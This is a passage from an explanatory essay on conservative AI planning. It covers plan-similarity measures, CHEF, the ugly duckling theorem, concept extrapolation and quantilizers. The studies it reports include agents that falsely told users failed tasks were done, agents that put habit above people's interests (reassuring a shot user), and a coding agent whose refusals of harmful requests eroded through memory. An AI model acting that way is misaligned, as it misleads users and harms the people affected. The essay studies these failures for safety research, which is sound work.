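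Experiments with AI agents (systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools) show how easily agents can keep a habit after the conditions that made it useful have changed. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested six models on a small calendar, task list and mail client. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail. An agent completed a task on one version, then received a similar task on either the same version or the other, without being told of any change.

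In one run, the calendar's field for participants had changed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent had the current definition, which listed "guests", but still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event without participants. The agent then told the user that it had scheduled the event.

The results partly support the fourth premise, because past success was very useful while conditions stayed the same. When the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, agents completed 63% of tasks without experience, 100% with experience of the current version, and only 23% with experience of the other version. Even with full documentation, agents with outdated experience completed only 26% to 49% of tasks, while agents with no experience completed 88% to 100%.

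With full documentation, success fell as the agent gained experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with full documentation, the agent reported that the task was done. One agent noted that a field was no longer in the definition but used it anyway, because "The tool accepted duration_minutes before."

The services were artificial, and the researchers chose changes that produced no error message, though many real changes do. But Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, found a similar weakness in agents that type commands into a computer's terminal and could see evidence of a change as they worked. An automated process examined successful runs, identified something each run depended on, and changed it while keeping the task possible. For example, it could make a folder read-only if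 the original solution had saved a file there.

Singh and colleagues tested agents on tasks with changes that defeated a known solution. Across seven models, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. The agents often came across evidence of the change without working out the cause or revising their approach, and the weaker ones tended to repeat what had just failed. Telling the agents what had changed recovered a substantial part of the loss. The figures do not measure how often such changes occur, because the study excluded changes that left the known solution working.

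Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed solutions where agents could find them as they worked. In over 90% of attempts at one set of tasks, agents saw documentation of a command that would return the complete solution, but they used it in fewer than 7%. The researchers concluded that agents look for the information they expect and seldom change their strategy when they find something else. But ignoring a ready-made answer could also be good conduct in a test, so this experiment is weaker evidence about unsafe habits than the other two.

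Most of these failures only left a task undone. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which a habit could hurt someone, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included a history of past actions and the feedback they had received. The researchers gave the cases to seven models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models put what had worked before ahead of the interests of the people concerned. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The researchers wrote the histories to elicit this behavior, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

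In another experiment, Shao and colleagues let a coding agent build up a memory of strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repair. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The strategies came from legitimate work, but they were also available to the agent when a request was harmful. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a related danger, in which a memory of what earned good feedback in an evaluation becomes a general strategy.

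None of these agents was a conservative planner. Their memories held what had succeeded or earned good ratings, and no responsible person had to approve an entry. A manager who reviewed the refunds might have kept them off an approved list. Approval would not have prevented the calendar error, though, because writing "attendees" was correct when the agent first did it.

Xu and colleagues also tested ways to make agents notice the change. With full documentation, a notice that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when placed next to the request, but lowered it to 29% when placed in the agent's standing instructions. With incomplete documentation, success was only 25% even when the instruction was next to the request. Having the agent check the stored result after acting brought success to 69% with incomplete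 documentation and 91% with full documentation, but took more than twice as many model calls as the same tasks needed with up-to-date experience.

An agent can correct a calendar entry if a later check finds a mistake, but a later check would not have saved the rocket. When nobody can undo a step, the check has to come before it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of agent safety, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, that agents in unfamiliar conditions can overextend familiar rules of thumb and produce plans that look plausible but are unsafe. One remedy they describe is to detect when conditions fall outside those in which the agent was tested, and then restrict it to reading information or require a person's approval. The cautious choice in those conditions is to do less, even when a customary plan is available.

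## What makes one plan similar to another

To prefer plans that resemble approved ones, a system needs a way to measure how similar two plans are. Yudkowsky didn't propose a measure. Several already exist in automated planning, the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Researchers developed them for other purposes, but a conservative planner could use any of them.

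### Counting actions

Sometimes a plan stops working because the world or the goal has changed, and a planner has to replace it. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that the replacement should stay close to the original. If people have already checked the original, for example, a similar plan leaves them less to check again. Their distance between plans p and p′ is the number of actions that appear in only one of them:

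D(p, p′) = |p − p′| + |p′ − p|

Here p − p′ means the actions left in p after removing those also in p′. An action that occurs twice counts twice. In their tests, adapting the old plan produced new plans closer to the old one than planning from scratch did, and it could also be more efficient.

Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007), in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, wanted planners to offer several plans that differ widely. If one combination of web services fails, for example, a very different backup is less likely to fail with it. They measured the distance between two plans by counting the actions that appear in only one of them and dividing by the total number of actions in the two plans. The distance runs from 0 for plans with the same actions to 1 for plans with none in common.

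Nguyen, Do and colleagues, in *Generating Diverse Plans to Handle Unknown and Partially Known User Preferences*, wanted variety because a planner often doesn't know what its user prefers, and it has a better chance of pleasing the user if it offers a choice. Their distance compares the actions that two plans share with all the actions in either plan. If A(p) is the set of actions in p, then:

δ(p, p′) = 1 − |A(p) ∩ A(p′)| / |A(p) ∪ A(p′)|

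Suppose the approved plan for making a burrito has five steps: drive to the shop, buy tortillas, buy beans, heat the beans, and roll the burrito. Plan B replaces buying the beans with taking them from a neighbour's kitchen without asking, and keeps the other four steps. Plan C is to order the tortillas online, order the beans online, microwave the beans, and roll the burrito.

The approved plan and plan B, the theft, contain six different actions between them and share four, so their distance is 1 − 4/6 = 0.33. The approved plan and plan C, the online order, contain eight different actions and share only the rolling, so their distance is 1 − 1/8 = 0.88. The theft is much closer to the approved plan by this measure, and the other two formulas give the same ranking. Fox and colleagues' count is 2 for the theft and 7 for the online order, and Srivastava and colleagues' version gives 0.20 and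 0.78.

The formulas suit their intended purpose. A person who has already checked the approved plan has only one new step to check in plan B, and would probably notice that it is a theft. A conservative planner, however, needs the distance to stand for the risk of unforeseen harm.

Nguyen and colleagues assumed that plans with different actions, states or causal structure are less likely to please the user equally. They needed this to be true only often enough to make a varied set of plans useful. Conservative planning needs a stronger assumption, because even if plans close to an approved one are usually harmless, an optimiser may find the few that are harmful.

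The length of a plan matters too. If an approved plan has 50 steps and a new plan replaces one of them with a theft, the distance is only 1 − 49/51 = 0.04. A designer could avoid this by comparing each step with the most similar approved step and judging the plan by its strangest step. But that requires a way to measure the distance between steps, and counting shared actions only shows whether two steps match. By that measure, "microwave the beans" differs from "heat the beans" as much as "burn down the kitchen" does.

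### Order, states and causal links

A plan can also go wrong because its steps come in a different order. Suppose the approved plan for removing a cooker is to turn off the gas and then disconnect the pipe. All three formulas give a distance of 0 between this plan and one that disconnects the pipe first. *Plan proximity* (Patrón and Birch, 2009) accounts for order by finding the longest series of actions that both plans contain in the same order. If m actions in the first plan and e in the second fall outside this series, and the plans have n₁ and n₂ actions in total, the difference is (m + e)/(n₁ + n₂). For the reversed cooker plan this is (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.5.

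But the number depends on how much of the order has changed, not on whether the change matters. Buying the beans before the tortillas scores 2/10 = 0.2. If the two gas steps come next to each other in a ten-step plan, reversing them scores only 2/20 = 0.1.

Patrón and Birch also compared the situations the two plans end in. They described each situation by a fixed list of facts, took the proportion of facts that differ, and combined this with the difference in actions. Suppose the list has 100 facts and the theft changes only one of them, whether the neighbour has beans. With equal weight on actions and outcome, the theft's similarity to the approved plan is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.01, or about 90%.

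Nguyen and colleagues offered a distance that uses every state along the way. A state is the set of facts that are true after a given step, and the difference between two states is:

Δ(s, s′) = 1 − |s ∩ s′| / |s ∪ s′|

The distance between the plans is the average of these differences over the steps of the longer plan. After the shorter plan ends, one version of the measure repeats its last state for the remaining steps, and another counts each remaining step as a difference of 1.

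To apply the first version to the burrito, suppose the planner tracks whether the cook has been to the shop, has tortillas, has beans, has heated the beans and has rolled the burrito. Each of these five facts stays true once it becomes true. Plan B then passes through the same states as the approved plan, so its distance is 0 and does not reflect the theft. The online order has a distance of 0.55.

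The theft shows up in the measured difference between the plans if the planner also tracks whether the neighbour has her beans. The states then differ by 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 at the last three steps, for an average of 0.12 over five steps. The average for the online order falls to 0.41, because the neighbour keeps her beans in both plans and this shared fact makes the states more alike. Adding any other fact that is true throughout, such as that the house has a roof, lowers both averages further.

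A more serious drawback for conservative planning is that a distance based on states can be small between plans that use entirely different means. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, two plans with no actions in common have a state distance of only 0.5. If a nanomachine brought about the same described states as a cook, in the same order, the distance between their plans would be 0, even though the nanomachine's plan is the one the planner should avoid in the burrito example.

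Nguyen and colleagues' third measure compares causal links. A causal link connects an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs that fact. The approved burrito plan has six, not counting links from facts that were true at the start. Driving to the shop makes the two purchases possible. Buying the tortillas makes rolling possible, buying the beans makes heating possible, and heating the beans also makes rolling possible. Rolling achieves the goal. The formula is the same as for actions, but applied to links. Plan B has five links and shares four of them with the approved plan, so its distance is 1 − 4/7 = 0.43. Plan C has four links and shares only the one from rolling to the goal, so its distance is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89.

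| Measure | Theft | Online order |
|---|---|---|
| Number of differing actions (Fox and colleagues) | 2 | 7 |
| Differing actions as a share of both plans' lengths (Srivastava and colleagues) | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Actions (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| States, leaving out the neighbour's beans | 0 | 0.55 |
| States, including the neighbour's beans | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Causal links | 0.43 | 0.89 |

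Causal links come closest to what Yudkowsky wanted, because they record how each step leads to the next. Comparing them puts the theft slightly further from the approved plan, since the beans no longer come from the trip to the shop. But a stolen tin makes heating possible in the same way as a bought one, and the link does not record what else the action did or whether anyone objected.

Requiring closeness on every measure would not exclude the theft, as the table shows. Which plans count as the same also depends on the measure. Srivastava and colleagues gave an example with three plans that achieve the same three goals. The first carries out three actions at once, the second carries them out one after another, and the third passes through the same states as the second but replaces two of the actions. Only the first two plans are identical if the measure compares sets of actions or causal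 links, and only the last two are identical if it compares states.

They also measured how closely action distance and state distance correspond, using six problems about transporting packages. When their planner had to find plans with very different states, the plans' action distance averaged only 0.485 times their state distance. When it had to find plans with different actions, the state distance averaged 1.26 times the action distance. Plans can therefore share many actions and still pass through quite different states, which is a problem for a planner that relies on familiar actions to produce familiar effects.

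### One changed ingredient

*CHEF* (Hammond, 1986) describes a program that plans by adapting its earlier plans. The program keeps a library of Szechwan recipes, each indexed by the goals it satisfies and the problems it avoids. The program's best-known case starts with a request for stir-fried beef and broccoli, a dish it has no recipe for.

1. CHEF looks for the recipe that best fits the request. *Stir-fried broccoli with tofu* and *stir-fried beef with green beans* each contain one of the two ingredients. As CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research in cognitive science, explains, the program breaks such a tie by estimating how much work it would take to supply what is missing. It chooses the beef recipe.
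2. It replaces the green beans with broccoli and adds a step to chop the broccoli.
3. It runs the new recipe in a simulation. The beef comes out well, but the broccoli is soggy.
4. It works out the cause. Beef gives off liquid as it fries, and the broccoli has been cooking in that liquid.
5. It looks up general repairs for a fault of this kind, in which a side effect of one step spoils another that happens at the same time. CHEF separates the two steps, so that the beef and broccoli fry separately and come together at the end.
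6. It stores the repaired recipe and notes that meat cooked with a crisp vegetable may lead to the same problem. When someone later asks for chicken with snow peas, it expects soggy peas and starts from the beef and broccoli recipe.

CHEF's first version differed from a successful recipe by only one green vegetable and a little chopping, so the two would have been close under any of the action measures. The dish failed because of how the vegetable reacts to liquid, which the comparison had left out until then. After the failure, CHEF also treated chicken and snow peas as similar to beef and broccoli, because the two dishes can fail in the same way even though they share no main ingredient.

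This supports comparing plans by their causes, but CHEF learned the relevant cause by spoiling a dish. That did no harm in a simulation, but a planner that had to poison someone to learn which ingredients to keep apart would be useless. Hammond pointed out in *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* that the same repairs also work on faults found before anyone carries out the plan. But the system can find such faults only if its model of the world includes them. CHEF could predict soggy broccoli because Hammond had given it rules about liquid and vegetables, but it could not have predicted botulism without rules about bacteria.

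Adapting an old plan is not guaranteed to be easier than making a new one. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler showed this in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (1995) by comparing the worst-case difficulty of the two tasks. They found that adapting a plan can be strictly harder than planning from scratch when the planner must keep as much of the old plan as possible, which they called "conservative" modification. The planner can't stop at the first plan that achieves the goal, as it could when planning from scratch, because it must also make sure that no other successful plan keeps more of the original. It also has to find a suitable plan in its library before it can start, and Nebel and Koehler showed that this search can itself be a bottleneck.

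Their worst-case result covers every possible problem, so it doesn't conflict with the finding by Fox and colleagues that repair could be faster in practice on the problems they chose to test. It does mean that a designer of a conservative planner can't assume the nearest acceptable plan is easy to find, and may have to settle for one that is fairly close.

### Goodman's objection

In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing until we say in what respect. One of his examples is luggage at an airport check-in desk. An onlooker may group the bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and passengers care about who owns them and where they are going, so they may disagree about which bags are most alike.

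Two people can also disagree about which burrito plan is closer to the approved one without either being mistaken about the plans. A cook might say the theft is closer, because both plans involve heating the beans on the stove. A lawyer would choose the online order, because somebody pays for the food in both.

Counting every property that two plans share doesn't free a designer from choosing which properties matter. Satosi Watanabe, a physicist who also worked on pattern recognition, proved this in a result called the ugly duckling theorem. The name comes from its implication that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans if every shared property has equal weight.

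The proof is short. Treat a property as the class of things that have it. With three plans, A for the approved one, B for the theft and C for the online order, there are eight possible classes:

- the empty class
- {A}, {B} and {C}
- {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}
- {A, B, C}

Of all possible classes of the plans A, B and C, exactly two contain both A and B, namely {A, B} and {A, B, C}. The other two pairs also share two classes each. With n plans, any pair shares 2^(n−2) classes, because a class that contains both can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 plans. Applying Nguyen and colleagues' formula to classes instead of actions therefore gives every pair the same distance. With three plans, each pair shares two of the six classes that contain at least one of them, so the distance is 1 − 2/6 ≈ 0.67.

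Most of these classes are artificial, and nobody would give "is either plan A or plan B" the same importance as "involves stealing". Watanabe likewise concluded that a measure of similarity has to give some properties more weight than others. The theorem still allows a useful distance for a particular purpose, as long as it is based on a judgement about which properties matter.

Suppose the designers give each kind of difference a weight and add up the weights. Plan B differs from the approved plan only in that the beans' owner did not agree. Plan C differs in three ways: the cook makes no trip, buys from an online seller and uses a microwave. With equal weights, Plan B, the theft, scores 1 and Plan C scores 3. For the theft to count as further away, the weight on the owner's agreement must exceed the other three weights put together. Designers who have thought of theft can easily arrange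 this, but they also have to think of poison, fire, fraud and anything else a plan might involve, and conservative planning was supposed to make such a list unnecessary.

The objection weakens the proposal but doesn't defeat it. Yudkowsky hoped that the preference would work in a system with only a poor grasp of human values. If the distance needs weights that reflect what people care about, measuring it requires some grasp of those values. The system may need less than it would for choosing the best outcome, because it only has to identify which kinds of difference are important, not which of two outcomes is better. For example, it could treat a change of medicine as more important than a change of napkins without determining which medicine someone should take.

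### The level of description

Whoever names the actions implicitly chooses which respects count in the action measures. In the burrito example, "buy beans" and "order beans online" are different actions only because the lists give them different names. If "buy" covers online orders and "heat" covers microwaving, plan C becomes: buy tortillas, buy beans, heat the beans, roll the burrito. It now shares four of five actions with the approved plan, and its distance falls from 0.88 to 0.20. The plan with the theft stays at 0.33, so plan C is now closer to the approved plan.

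An even more general description reverses the order again. If the planner calls every way of getting food "obtain", the theft matches the approved plan in all five steps. If each step is instead as specific as "remove this tin from this shelf at five past six", no two shopping trips have a step in common.

| How the planner describes the steps | Theft | Online order | Same shopping trip a week later |
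|---|---|---|---|
| "Obtain" covers buying, ordering and taking, and "heat" covers microwaving | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Buy" covers ordering, and "heat" covers microwaving | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0 |
| As in the original lists | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Each step names a particular object and time | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row agrees with most people's judgement, but only because the word "buy" already includes the idea that the owner has agreed to the exchange. The moral distinction comes from the description, not the formula. The same description wouldn't distinguish safe beans from contaminated ones. Buying a tin from a batch the shop has recalled for contamination is still "buy beans", so the distance is 0.

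A designer could rule out some levels of detail by comparing approved plans with one another. If two ordinary shopping trips have a distance of 1, the description is too fine. The designer could choose the most detailed level at which approved plans of the same kind remain close. This helps with the bottom row of the table, but it depends on how varied the approved plans are. If every approved trip went to the same shop, a description that names the shop would pass the test, and going to the shop next door would count as a departure.

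It also matters who chooses the vocabulary for describing plans, and when. A system that writes its own descriptions while it searches can make nearly any plan look familiar by describing it in general enough terms, as with the dismantled star that was described as "a nearby source" of raw materials. The designers would do better to fix the vocabulary before the search starts. However, a fixed vocabulary may have no name for a truly new kind of action. The planner must then treat the action as unfamiliar or force it under an old name, and only the first option is cautious.

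### Causes and appearances

A camera above the kitchen table would record almost the same scene at the end of all three burrito plans. So the planner has to compare what caused each scene rather than the images, as Arbital proposes for the burritos themselves.

Plans can use different means even when the actions look the same. A nurse injecting a patient with salt solution makes the same movements, with a similar syringe of clear liquid, as one injecting a dangerous dose of potassium. A plan distance based on video of the movements, or on descriptions that omit the drug, treats the two injections as identical. To tell them apart, the planner has to represent what is in the syringe and what it will do in the body.

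Causes also include facts that can't be found by examining the objects. A stolen tin of beans is physically the same as a bought one but differs in how the cook got it and whether the owner agreed, so the planner has to compare the history of the tin.

Comparing causes protects against plans that merely look right to a sensor, but the comparison is only as accurate as the system's model. It doesn't help when the system, or everyone, has misunderstood how an approved plan works, as happened with leaded petrol.

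There is some tension between this advice and the reason for being conservative. A system with a complete and correct causal model could predict the harm directly and would have less need to prefer old methods. Conservative planning is most useful to a system that can tell that a new plan produces burritos by an unusual process, but can't predict everything the process will do. It is plausible that a system could be in this position. A person who knows no chemistry can still see that a recipe calling for an unlabelled white powder is unlike other recipes.

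### Concepts from people and concepts from training

People can usually tell which similarities matter without being told. If asked which plan is more like the approved one, with the risk of harm in mind, most people would readily choose an online order over a burglary. So perhaps the planner can learn which similarities matter from people's judgements, or use concepts it learned from training on human writing.

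The planner can learn about the weights from people's judgements. If a person accepts the online order and rejects the theft, and the planner should rank accepted plans as closer, the weight on the owner's agreement must be greater than the weights on the trip, the seller and the microwave together. Each further judgement narrows the possible weights. But the planner cannot learn how much clean water matters, for example, if every plan that people judged used it, because a feature's weight can be inferred only if the feature varies.

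The concepts a language model learns in training apply to far more situations than any set of judgements collected for comparing plans. Language models turn a description into a list of numbers, and descriptions with related meanings tend to get similar lists, so a designer could use the distance between lists to measure how similar two plans are. But this distance partly reflects which words occur in the same sorts of sentence. "Buy the beans" and "steal the beans" may get similar lists because both are about getting beans.

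An untested proposal by TurnTrout for cautious image classifiers depends on a similar step. The system first compresses each picture into a short list of numbers. A classifier then works on these lists and receives a penalty for the share of the space that it labels as anything other than unknown, which encourages it to label points far from its examples as unknown. TurnTrout noted that the compressed space must have enough dimensions to keep unknown pictures out of areas that known classes occupy. Compressing plans carries a similar risk. If the compression drops the owner's agreement, the theft and the purchase become the same point, and no later penalty can separate them.

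Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for the company Aligned AI, has addressed the more general problem of how an old concept should apply to a new situation. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the alignment research podcast AXRP, he described two parts of this problem. *Model splintering* happens when the features behind a goal stop occurring together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the goal to the resulting situation. Some cases are trivial, such as whether a car is still a car after being repainted. In others, the concept can reasonably be extended in several ways. The everyday idea of temperature, for instance, leads both to a quantity in physics and to an account of how heat and cold feel.

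Armstrong illustrated the problem with an AI that learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and earns the AI a reward, while every other face has the word "sad". As long as the faces and the words agree, it doesn't matter which the AI relies on. But once it learns to change the words, it can produce a miserable face labelled "happy". Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark for the response they want. When a system notices that two features no longer occur together, it should generate several possible interpretations of the reward.

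The burrito plans splinter in the same way. Suppose that in every approved plan the cook goes to the shop and pays for the food. These two features separate in the theft, where the cook goes to the shop for the tortillas but doesn't pay for the beans, and in the online order, where the cook pays but stays at home. A system that detected this would have two candidates for what made the approved plans acceptable. A very cautious planner could require both, but it would then reject the online order along with the theft. Otherwise, somebody needs to tell it that paying is what matters.

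This is more promising than a fixed distance, because the planner doesn't have to choose in advance the respects in which plans should be similar. It only has to detect when two of them diverge. But there are many possible respects. In Armstrong's example, each image shows one handwritten digit above another, and two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer can find hundreds, since the upper left curve of either zero is enough to get the label right. Armstrong observed that further, unlabelled images can show which features are worth separating. If the system sees many images with a zero above a one, it should distinguish top from bottom, but if it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should make a different distinction.

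A planner could use records of ordinary life in the same way. They contain many thefts and online orders, so the system would have a good chance of learning that going to a shop and paying are separate things. The records help much less with a method that nobody has used, because no one has yet seen which familiar features it will separate. For example, every approved way of making burritos also leaves the kitchen air breathable, and a new manufacturing process might be the first that does not.

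Armstrong was fairly hopeful about extrapolation, but he presented this as a belief he had not proved. He expected that an AI trained on videos of happy people, if it also had a good model of the world, could find the idea of actual happy people without much trouble, even though a goal of producing more such videos would fit the training data better. His mathematical framework is general enough to produce toy cases in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails, usually because there are too many options and a wrong choice would do too much harm. He thought experiments would settle more than theory could.

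Armstrong's examples from history support the same mixed view. The claim that "all men are created equal" led by traceable steps to votes for women, although the people who wrote it intended nothing of the kind. Armstrong counts this as a successful extrapolation, but people argued for well over a century about which similarities mattered, and a planner making everyday decisions needs an answer sooner. The planner could instead estimate how probable a plan is among those that people would make. This replaces the distance with a probability but still requires a model that describes plans in some vocabulary.

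## Sampling from ordinary plans: the quantilizer

Ordering beans online is far from the approved burrito plan by most measures of distance, but many people do it. A planner that judges plans by their probability instead of their distance needs a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over ordinary plans.

### Typical plans and the most probable plan

Always choosing the most probable plan may not be the most conservative approach. In 2022, Yudkowsky advised avoiding the least surprising solution, because a solution at that extreme may be strange in other ways too.

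Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, since heads is the likelier result on every toss, but its probability is only about 3 in 100,000 (0.9^100). Any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails is billions of times less probable. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so together they have a 13% chance of occurring. The chance of getting between 84 and 96 heads is about 97%.

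The same thing happens with plans. If a cleaner tests the smoke alarm on one visit in ten, chosen at random, the single most probable record of 100 visits contains no tests. A planner that copied this record would never test the alarm, although almost every such cleaner would test it at least once in 100 visits.

One way to make the advice precise is to measure a sequence's surprise as −log₂ of its probability. All heads has a surprise of about 15 bits, while a run with 90 heads has about 47, which is also the average over all runs. A planner that searches for plans with close to average surprise could still find one that looks very odd, like 90 heads followed by 10 tails, which has exactly the same surprise as any other run with 90 heads. A random draw would almost never produce such a plan.

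### How a quantilizer chooses

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, later the first author of the 2016 research agenda, proposed the quantilizer, a system that makes such a random draw but favours plans with high scores. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a human and an optimiser if the base distribution reflects what humans would do.

A quantilizer needs an objective U, a base distribution γ and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It then chooses a plan in three steps:

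1. Rank the plans by U, with the best first.
2. Go down the ranking until the plans' probabilities under γ add up to q. If the last plan takes the total past q, count only as much of its probability as fits.
3. Pick one of these plans at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

Here is an example with q = 0.1. The numbers are invented, and the scores reflect only taste and speed.

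| Plan | Score | Probability under γ | Probability that the quantilizer picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a burrito from the neighbour's kitchen | 10 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Buy one from the restaurant next door | 9 | 4% | 40% |
| Cook with fresh beans | 7 | 20% | 59% |
| Cook with tinned beans | 5 | 75.9% | 0% |

An optimiser always chooses the theft, while the quantilizer chooses it 1% of the time, ten times as often as people do. At q = 1 the quantilizer samples from the base distribution γ. As q approaches 0, it behaves increasingly like an optimiser that can choose only plans with nonzero probability under γ.

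A designer can approximate a quantilizer without calculating any plan's probability. For q = 0.1, the system could draw 1,000 plans from γ, score them and pick one at random from the best 100. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) describes a cruder method of drawing 1/q plans and returning the best. With ten draws, there is a 35% chance that none comes from the top tenth, so this method is sometimes a little less selective and sometimes more.

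### The limit on expected cost

The objective leaves things out, so let c(p) be the hidden cost of plan p, meaning the harm that U does not count. Nobody needs to know c. The only requirement is that it is never negative. Let Q(p) be the probability that the quantilizer picks p. Step 3 divides each counted probability by q, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

Q(p) ≤ γ(p)/q

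Multiplying both sides by c(p) and adding up over all plans gives:

Σ Q(p)c(p) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(p)c(p)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of a plan drawn from γ. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, however the cost is spread among the plans.

Taylor also proved that no other method achieves a higher expected score with the same limit on cost. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains the reasoning. If a method picks some plan more than 1/q times as often as γ does, it breaks the limit when all the hidden cost lies in that plan. So a method that keeps the limit for every possible cost can pick each plan at most 1/q times as often as γ does. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under that cap because it gives the highest-scoring plan as much probability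 as the cap allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1.

The argument also counts against a planner that always returns one plan, even if it favors ordinary plans. Carey considers a system that adds a bonus to the scores of probable plans and returns the plan with the highest total. If that plan has a probability of one in a billion under γ, its expected cost could be a billion times that of the base distribution. A planner that always returned the nearest plan by some measure of distance would have the same weakness.

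If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses a disastrous plan at most one time in 10,000. The risk is that high only if every disastrous plan scores in the top 1%. If disasters are just as common among high-scoring plans as among others, the risk stays at one in a million.

Even so, a system that made 10,000 plans at the limit would cause one disaster on average. Taylor and colleagues wanted stronger guarantees in their 2016 agenda, such as that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period. Showing that at most one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous is also hard. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would require about three million ordinary plans without a disaster.

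### Choosing q

A smaller q raises the score but weakens the limit on expected cost. Suppose the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. One ordinary plan in a million is disastrous, and the average hidden cost of an ordinary plan, including the disasters, is 1 point. The last column subtracts the largest possible expected cost from the average score.

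| q | Average score | Highest possible risk of disaster | Guaranteed average after hidden costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 126 | 1 in 100,000 | 116 |
| 0.01 | 140 | 1 in 10,000 | 40 |
| 0.001 | 151 | 1 in 1,000 | −849 |

Each tenfold cut in q adds fewer points than the one before, while the possible harm grows tenfold. Of these four values, 0.1 has the best guarantee when the average hidden harm is 1 point. If the average is 5 points, the guarantee at 0.1 falls to 76, which is lower than the 95 guaranteed by imitating ordinary plans. The right q therefore depends on the average hidden harm, which by definition the designers have not measured.

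Computation grows too, since finding a plan in the top thousandth takes about a thousand draws. Jermyn thought the gain in ability was so small for the computation required that developers might do better to build a bigger model and train it for longer.

### Five choices in a row

The limit applies to one choice. Suppose a plan has five steps and the system quantilizes each one separately at q = 0.1, drawing from what people would ordinarily do at that point. Each step can become up to ten times as likely, so a given five-step plan can become up to 100,000 times as likely. If one ordinary five-step plan in a million is disastrous, the risk of disaster can rise to one in ten. Quantilizing the whole plan once at q = 0.1 would keep that risk to at most one in 100,000.

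Each step the system takes is in the top tenth of ordinary steps. But only one ordinary plan in 100,000 has all five steps in the top tenth, so the plan as a whole is very unusual.

To keep the overall factor at ten, the system would have to use q = 0.63 for each of the five steps. With 100 steps it would need q = 0.977, so it could discard only about the worst 2% of options at each step and would do little more than imitate.

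The guarantee weakens less if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps. If the system cooks five separate meals and each has its own risk of food poisoning, quantilizing each meal at 0.1 raises the expected number of poisonings at most tenfold. The factor of 100,000 matters when the harm depends on how the steps combine.

Repeated training can multiply the factors in the same way. A reader of Jermyn's post suggested feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that its standard of work gradually improves. If a system quantilizes at q = 0.5 and each round's outputs become the next base distribution, ten rounds can make some plans 1,024 times as likely as they were at the start. The gradual pace did not reassure Jermyn, who thought there might be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model.

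### Quantilal control

LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an index of writing on the subject, lists quantilal control, a 2018 extension by Vanessa Kosoy. It handles long series of decisions by treating harm as a property of situations. It uses a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken there. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and one policy, σ, serves as the ordinary one.

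Each state may carry a hidden penalty. The designers don't know the penalties, but they assume that the ordinary policy's average penalty is at most 1. Kosoy's system looks for the policy π with the best result under the worst penalties consistent with that assumption. She proved that this means choosing π to maximise:

average reward of π − η × max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)

Here η sets how much hidden harm matters, and Z_π(s) is the share of time π spends in state s, with later moments usually counting for less. These shares make up the policy's occupancy measure. If an ordinary cleaner spends 2% of the time in the server room and a robot would spend 10% there, the ratio for that room is 5. The formula penalises the robot for its largest ratio across all rooms. If the robot enters a room the cleaner never enters, the ratio is infinite, which rules out the policy.

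The formula depends only on where the robot ends up spending its time, so making a thousand small decisions doesn't multiply the penalty by a thousand. Kosoy also showed that a computer can find a suitable policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Such a policy may have to make some choices at random, as a quantilizer does.

But the method assumes that all states are listed, that the effects of every action are known, and that harm belongs to single states. If a fire starts only when the robot carries solvent from the storeroom to the boiler room, neither room is dangerous by itself. Each state would have to include what the robot is carrying as well as where it is.

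### Finding a safe base distribution

A quantilizer's protection comes from its base distribution, γ, which does not have to consist of human plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution, in which any given bizarre outcome is as probable as any given customary one. The quantilizer's expected harm is still at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, but here the base distribution's expected harm is that of choosing an outcome at random.

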